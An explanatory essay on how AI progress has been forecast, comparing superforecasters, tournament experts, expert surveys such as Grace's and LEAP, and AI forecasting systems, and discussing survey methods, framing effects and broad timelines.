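By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

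Both groups' forecasts about AI were badly wrong, and the superforecasters' were worse. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
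| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

As simple yes-or-no forecasts, the Olympiad figures would have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where a coin toss gets 0.25.

On climate technology, by contrast, forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. The two groups were equally accurate overall despite this difference, but its effect on their scores depended on the mix of questions.

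Individual participants also failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. This supports the extrapolators only modestly, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suit simple algorithms.

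The most awkward finding for this community is that participants who had been more accurate on the 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. People trust superforecasters because of their short-run record, but here that record did not help in deciding whose estimate for 2100 to believe.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on AGI. To get a clear answer, the organisers asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. This exact rule will produce a definite answer, but forecasters had to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology.

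### Two communities, one model

Epoch's Direct Approach uses scaling laws to estimate the compute that transformative AI would need. Hadshar and the institute replaced Epoch's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from the tournament, so extrapolators and superforecasters can be compared directly. The last column below compounds the spending figures over ten years.

| Source | Largest training run | Growth per year | After ten years |
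|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | $60 million (2023 estimate) | 34% to 91.4% | $1.1 billion to $40 billion |
| Superforecasters | $35 million (2024 forecast) | 6.4% to 11% | $65 million to $99 million |
| Tournament experts | $60 million (2024 forecast) | 5.7% to 19.5% | $104 million to $356 million |

The growth ranges are defined differently. Epoch's is an 80% confidence interval based on past trends. The tournament ranges come from the median participant's 5th and 95th percentile forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so they nominally cover 90%. They also describe average growth over 26 years, and participants may have expected more of it to come early. These differences can't explain the gap, because after ten years the bottom of Epoch's range is eleven times the top of the superforecasters'.

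Actual spending soon exceeded the superforecasters' figures. Epoch's estimate for 2023 was well above what the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, while the top of the superforecasters' range for 2034 was just under $100 million. Altman's figure may cover more than the final training run, so the comparison is rough, but the forecasts were clearly too low.

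The model's median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending accounted for more of the difference than anything else.

Superforecasters did not believe even the later date. With their own inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, they said 3.75%. Experts said 16%, while the model gave 65% with their inputs. The direct question counted AI as transformative only if world output in some year rose more than 15% above its previous peak. This demanding standard may explain part of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that superforecasters doubted the model itself.

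### Base rates and deference

The participants explained in writing why they forecast such low growth. Several teams noted that the cost of the largest training runs had stayed at around $10 million for some years. One team wrote that rates of improvement like the 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over seven years "usually revert to the mean". Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google.

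Forecasters win tournaments with this kind of reasoning because most dramatic changes fizzle out, so betting against them is usually right. Some evidence also supported it in 2022. One team observed that an older trend implied a training run costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion by 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. But forecasters who habitually expect growth to slow will be badly wrong when it doesn't, and a good average score can hide that failure if most questions are about elections and interest rates.

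Critics also suspect groupthink. Superforecasters know that their colleagues are usually accurate, so each can reasonably expect to improve their score by deferring to the others. If they all do this, their agreement is weaker evidence. Experts began with much higher forecasts of the cost of training runs than superforecasters did. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts, and the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. The experts' original forecasts were closer to the truth, so if they were deferring to the superforecasters' better record, doing so made them less accurate.

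The reply is that superforecasters have often disagreed with the crowd. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) gives the example of March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures markets swung towards expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. In September 2025 they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while markets stayed in the low 90s. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and presumably chose its best examples. These are decent evidence that superforecasters don't defer to outsiders, but little evidence about whether they defer to each other. They also don't answer the point about base rates, since the Federal Reserve has been setting interest rates for decades and forecasters have plenty of precedent.

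### What a tournament number lends its users

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat forecasting as one of four practices that sustain the AI safety community, along with online community-building, prize competitions and research. They trace the community's ideas partly to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. They write that the community fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that its members carry its ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

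Forecasting platforms can lend such a community authority by turning a worry about extinction, which sounds like an opinion, into a number that looks like a measurement. The figure "3% by 2100" came from a tournament with scoring rules and prizes, but nobody has ever scored a forecast of that kind. The tournament's experts were also not a neutral sample. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, and about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the follow-up discussion, also recommended people for the worried group.

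But the tournament also produced a much lower estimate that the community's opponents could cite. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who stayed may have been the more worried ones.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, used these forecasts to examine whether faster science is worth its dangers, and the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts were used. Karger thinks this is the right way to use them. If a decision is the same at 0.38% and at 3%, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision, but if the decision changes, the person making it should be less confident. Karger also accepts that officials find it hard to act on a bare number from strangers recruited online, and easier to trust analysts who can explain how something would happen.

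### AI systems with records of their own

The institute also runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems with questions about events that have not yet happened. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the paper that introduced it, explains that questions about past events are unreliable tests because a model may have learned the answers in training. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

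In February 2026, superforecasters in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, expected AI to beat their ForecastBench score by 2028. The experts, who are usually more bullish about AI than superforecasters, said 2030. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before.

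Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The institute acknowledged that its statistical method for making comparisons with the 2024 scores becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Other comparisons still favoured people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used Metaculus results to estimate that the best AI systems would score about 31 in July 2026, against 36 for top professional forecasters.

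A more technical objection is that forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price and can copy it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the prices they had been shown. He found that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once he corrected for the number of tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. The objection therefore weakens the claim that AI has shown independent judgement on these questions, but it weakens the same claim about humans almost as much.

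Tournament forecasters have long argued that a good record should count for more than credentials. By that standard, they have little reason to trust an AI system less than a person with the same score. Good Judgment defends human forecasters partly by citing skills that ForecastBench does not measure, such as working in a team and choosing the right question. These skills may well matter, but they are harder to score, so a community that relies on them has to ask for trust partly on grounds other than its forecasting record.

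AI systems can also build up a record much faster. By August, some had forecasts on as many as 3,076 resolved market questions, while the superforecasters had 57. Records that long would allow much finer checks of calibration on near-term events, but they would not help with forecasts about 2100, since no AI system has a scored record on unprecedented events either. Ownership may become a problem sooner, because Google DeepMind and xAI entered some of the leading systems, and the most accurate forecasters of AI could belong to the companies whose progress they forecast.

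## Forecasting AI by surveying experts

Survey researchers choose forecasters for their knowledge of AI, regardless of their past forecasting success. A typical respondent has published at a leading machine-learning conference but has no scored record of predictions. These respondents have seen the technology develop up close, so they should recognise obstacles and solutions that outsiders miss.

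Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) gives two reasons for collecting guesses about events that nobody can model reliably. First, the surveys showed that people who work in AI do worry about extinction, which had often been denied. The median respondent has always put the chance of human extinction or something similar at 5% or more. Second, a government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology already relies on some guess about the future, and Grace would rather it used the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of a few.

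### Choosing whom to ask

The choice of respondents can change a survey's results. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) examines an earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which 170 people answered. Only 29 were leading AI experts, judged by citations, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who work on AGI presumably think it achievable. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences and found statistically significant differences between the conferences in every forecast. Those at the conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and were less uncertain.

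Grace's team tries to avoid this problem by writing to everyone who has recently published in certain conferences or journals. For the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the team contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people from five conferences and a journal took part in the 2023 survey, 15% of those contacted.

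A 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but it could bias the results if worried researchers were more likely to answer. To reduce this risk, the team mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and paid respondents, typically $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit because questions about extinction annoyed them. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the figure, but it also means that many of the people behind it had given the subject little thought.

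### Turning answers into a date

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. In 2023, half of them were given the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half were given periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, the cumulative gamma distribution, to each person's three points. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's curve, the pooled forecast for year t is the average over all n respondents:

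F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which the pooled chance, F, reaches 50%. Suppose three respondents put the chance of some milestone by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%. The pooled chance is 50%, the same as if all three had said 50%, so a single date doesn't show how much they disagree.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the pooling require judgement. For example, a gamma curve always climbs to 100%, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never be reached. For distant dates, the curve may also have to extend decades past the last year a respondent considered.

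Forecasts depend even more on whether respondents supply years or probabilities. For machines that outperform people at every task, the answers of respondents who supplied years put an even chance within 17 years, and the answers of those who supplied probabilities put it within 34 years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally and estimated an even chance by 2047.

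### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked about two very similar milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. "Full automation of labour" arrives when the same is true of every occupation. For both, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The table gives the years in which the pooled forecasts reached a 50% probability.

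| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The respondents predicted that machines would be able to do every task (high-level machine intelligence) 69 years before they could do every occupation (full automation). But occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

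Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. They call the gap a framing effect to the extent that the questions describe the same event, but they also list differences that might explain it. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some respondents may have counted physical work only when they thought about occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. That last mistake is easy to make. In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues also describe full automation as requiring "economic deployment".

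Most respondents probably have no date in mind before someone asks, so they work one out on the spot, and the wording of the question affects what they think of. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. Graduates who saw example odds of other rare events gave far lower estimates.

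Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates, because the wording has stayed almost the same. The forecast date for machines being able to do all tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for all occupations becoming automatable moved 48 years earlier. But the pooled dates for 32 narrower tasks moved by only one year on average, so respondents' forecasts changed far more for the distant future than for the specific skills that would lead there.

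The forecasts for those narrower tasks have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's milestones with events about six years later and judged the experts "just right" overall. A forecast about mathematics was much less accurate. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in the newest survey, from December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. When respondents in 2023 named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own jobs.

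### A panel with scores

Surveys like these are also slow to produce results. In October 2025, ten months after the newest one, Grace said its results were still to come. The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 partly to track opinion more closely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from technology companies, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The panel is due to run for three years.

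LEAP surveys experts, as earlier surveys did, but asks them the kind of questions used in forecasting tournaments. Panellists give probabilities and numerical estimates for outcomes that will mostly become known, such as benchmark scores, hiring and data-centre capacity, and they explain their reasoning in writing. The institute can therefore find out which experts forecast well and see what they believe about questions that nobody can score yet. This could improve on Grace's surveys, which give careful and careless forecasters equal weight. It may not help with the most distant questions, though, since the institute could not tell from accuracy on short-run questions in its 2022 tournament who was right about extinction.

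The early forecasts of AI's abilities were much too low. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a top score on it of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Experts also seem to have underestimated progress in coding. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, by solving five of 15 problems. Each problem was worth almost seven percentage points, so luck could have affected the score, but the 2030 forecast looks far too cautious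 even with a generous allowance for that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest forecast for AGI, from a survey in April and May. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median of 2047.

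The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI is recognised this century, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, though multiplying two medians is only approximate. An even chance comes between 2050 and 2065. The panel's date is later than the 2047 that Grace's respondents gave in 2023 for high-level machine intelligence, even though that definition is more demanding, covering every task, including physical ones, and more than two years of rapid progress separate the surveys. The difference could come from the panel's membership or from the wording, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two.

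Panellists were also forecasting their colleagues' future opinion, just as participants in the 2022 tournament had to forecast Bostrom's. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report on the panel because it misinterpreted this kind of forecast, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Experts had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that events most closely matched a "rapid" scenario for AI, but the report presented this as a 23% probability of that scenario.

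### Which group forecast best?

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and compared the groups. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

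This is decent evidence that nearly everyone expected too little from AI itself, but much weaker evidence about whose forecasts to trust next time. When progress keeps beating expectations, the group that predicted the most progress will usually look most accurate, whatever its reasoning. The forecasts also tend to fail together, because a better model raises scores in mathematics and coding at once and brings in more revenue. A dozen misses may therefore be little more evidence than one.

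Company leaders' forecasts are also not directly comparable with the panellists', because panellists had to answer every question, whereas leaders chose what to predict and when. Leaders see unreleased models and decide what their companies build. Some of their boldest forecasts are still unresolved. In January 2025, for example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

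Other results from the same period do not fit the ranking neatly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a separate survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. Its respondents underestimated the result on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points, but on mathematics they expected more by December 2025 than most LEAP panellists expected a year later. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, however, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts said 2030.

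Todd's account of past mistakes is more useful than the ranking. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would stay on its faster recent trend or return to the older, slower one. Todd often forecast something halfway between, a mistake any group could make. By the end of 2025 Todd had stopped doing this, and the forecasts improved.

### Who counts as an expert?

Grace's surveys define expertise by publication in machine learning. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that this definition is too narrow for the question of whether AGI will transform society. It divides the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", who disagree on three questions that knowing how to train a neural network does not answer: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology follows a lasting pattern of acceleration.

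Fisher and Severini give the example of the American historian Henry Adams, who generalised from the growth of coal extraction to a law of accelerating progress. In 1909 Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues more subtly that each technology eventually levels off but is replaced by one that improves faster, so overall progress stays exponential. This is a claim about history, which a historian may be better placed to check than a computer scientist. Fisher and Severini also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, who attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and admits to being "mildly depressed".

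There are still good reasons to defer to technical specialists, several of which Fisher and Severini acknowledge. Most politicians and voters understand little of how AI works and rely on metaphors and on cues from prominent people. Whether developers will run short of chips or data, or reach a point where larger models stop improving, is a technical question. The forecasting record also favors the specialists a little, since AI experts came closer than superforecasters on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament and again in Todd's comparison. But technical knowledge should help most with benchmark scores, so that record is weak evidence about how well specialists forecast employment, politics or war, where the outcome depends on how people respond.

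Surveying a wider range of experts does not necessarily produce more agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports foreign-policy specialists' views on who would have the most advanced AI in 2035 and who would govern it. They agreed that governments were failing to keep up but disagreed about almost everything else. Historians and diplomats have no scored record of forecasting unprecedented technologies either, so the best reason to include them is that they may notice assumptions that machine-learning researchers share.

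The choice of experts has political consequences. In May 2023 many prominent researchers signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini object that Guterres presented a divided community as united. Unlike an open letter, a survey can show this division. Fisher and Severini also warn that a belief in inevitable transformation encourages companies and countries to race for it, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

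### Broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should respond to lasting disagreement among well-informed people by spreading probability over many years, instead of trying to decide which experts are right about the date. Anyone who settles on a narrow range must believe that equally capable people who disagree are very unlikely to have judged better, and Ord sees no good grounds for that belief. Many of the experts are also very uncertain. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* had a median of 2030 for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050.

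Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. A minister shouldn't use such a wide range to justify planning for whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Governments should prepare for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready, while other people start projects that take a decade to produce results, such as founding a research field.

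Ord suggests that one could do a lot worse than mix several experts' distributions, as Grace's team does when it averages its respondents' curves. But if the wording of a question can move the answer by 69 years, some of the spread between respondents probably reflects confusion about the question, and a planner who adopts the whole spread adopts that confusion too. A very broad forecast is also hard to prove wrong, since almost any date falls inside it.

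New evidence can justify narrowing the range, and some forecasters think they have it. In their November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, Lifland and colleagues put more than half of the probability on a single year, although Ord discussed a different milestone. Outsiders who cannot inspect the confidential evidence behind the forecast have more reason to keep a broad range, at least until experts who began with later dates have seen that evidence and changed their minds.
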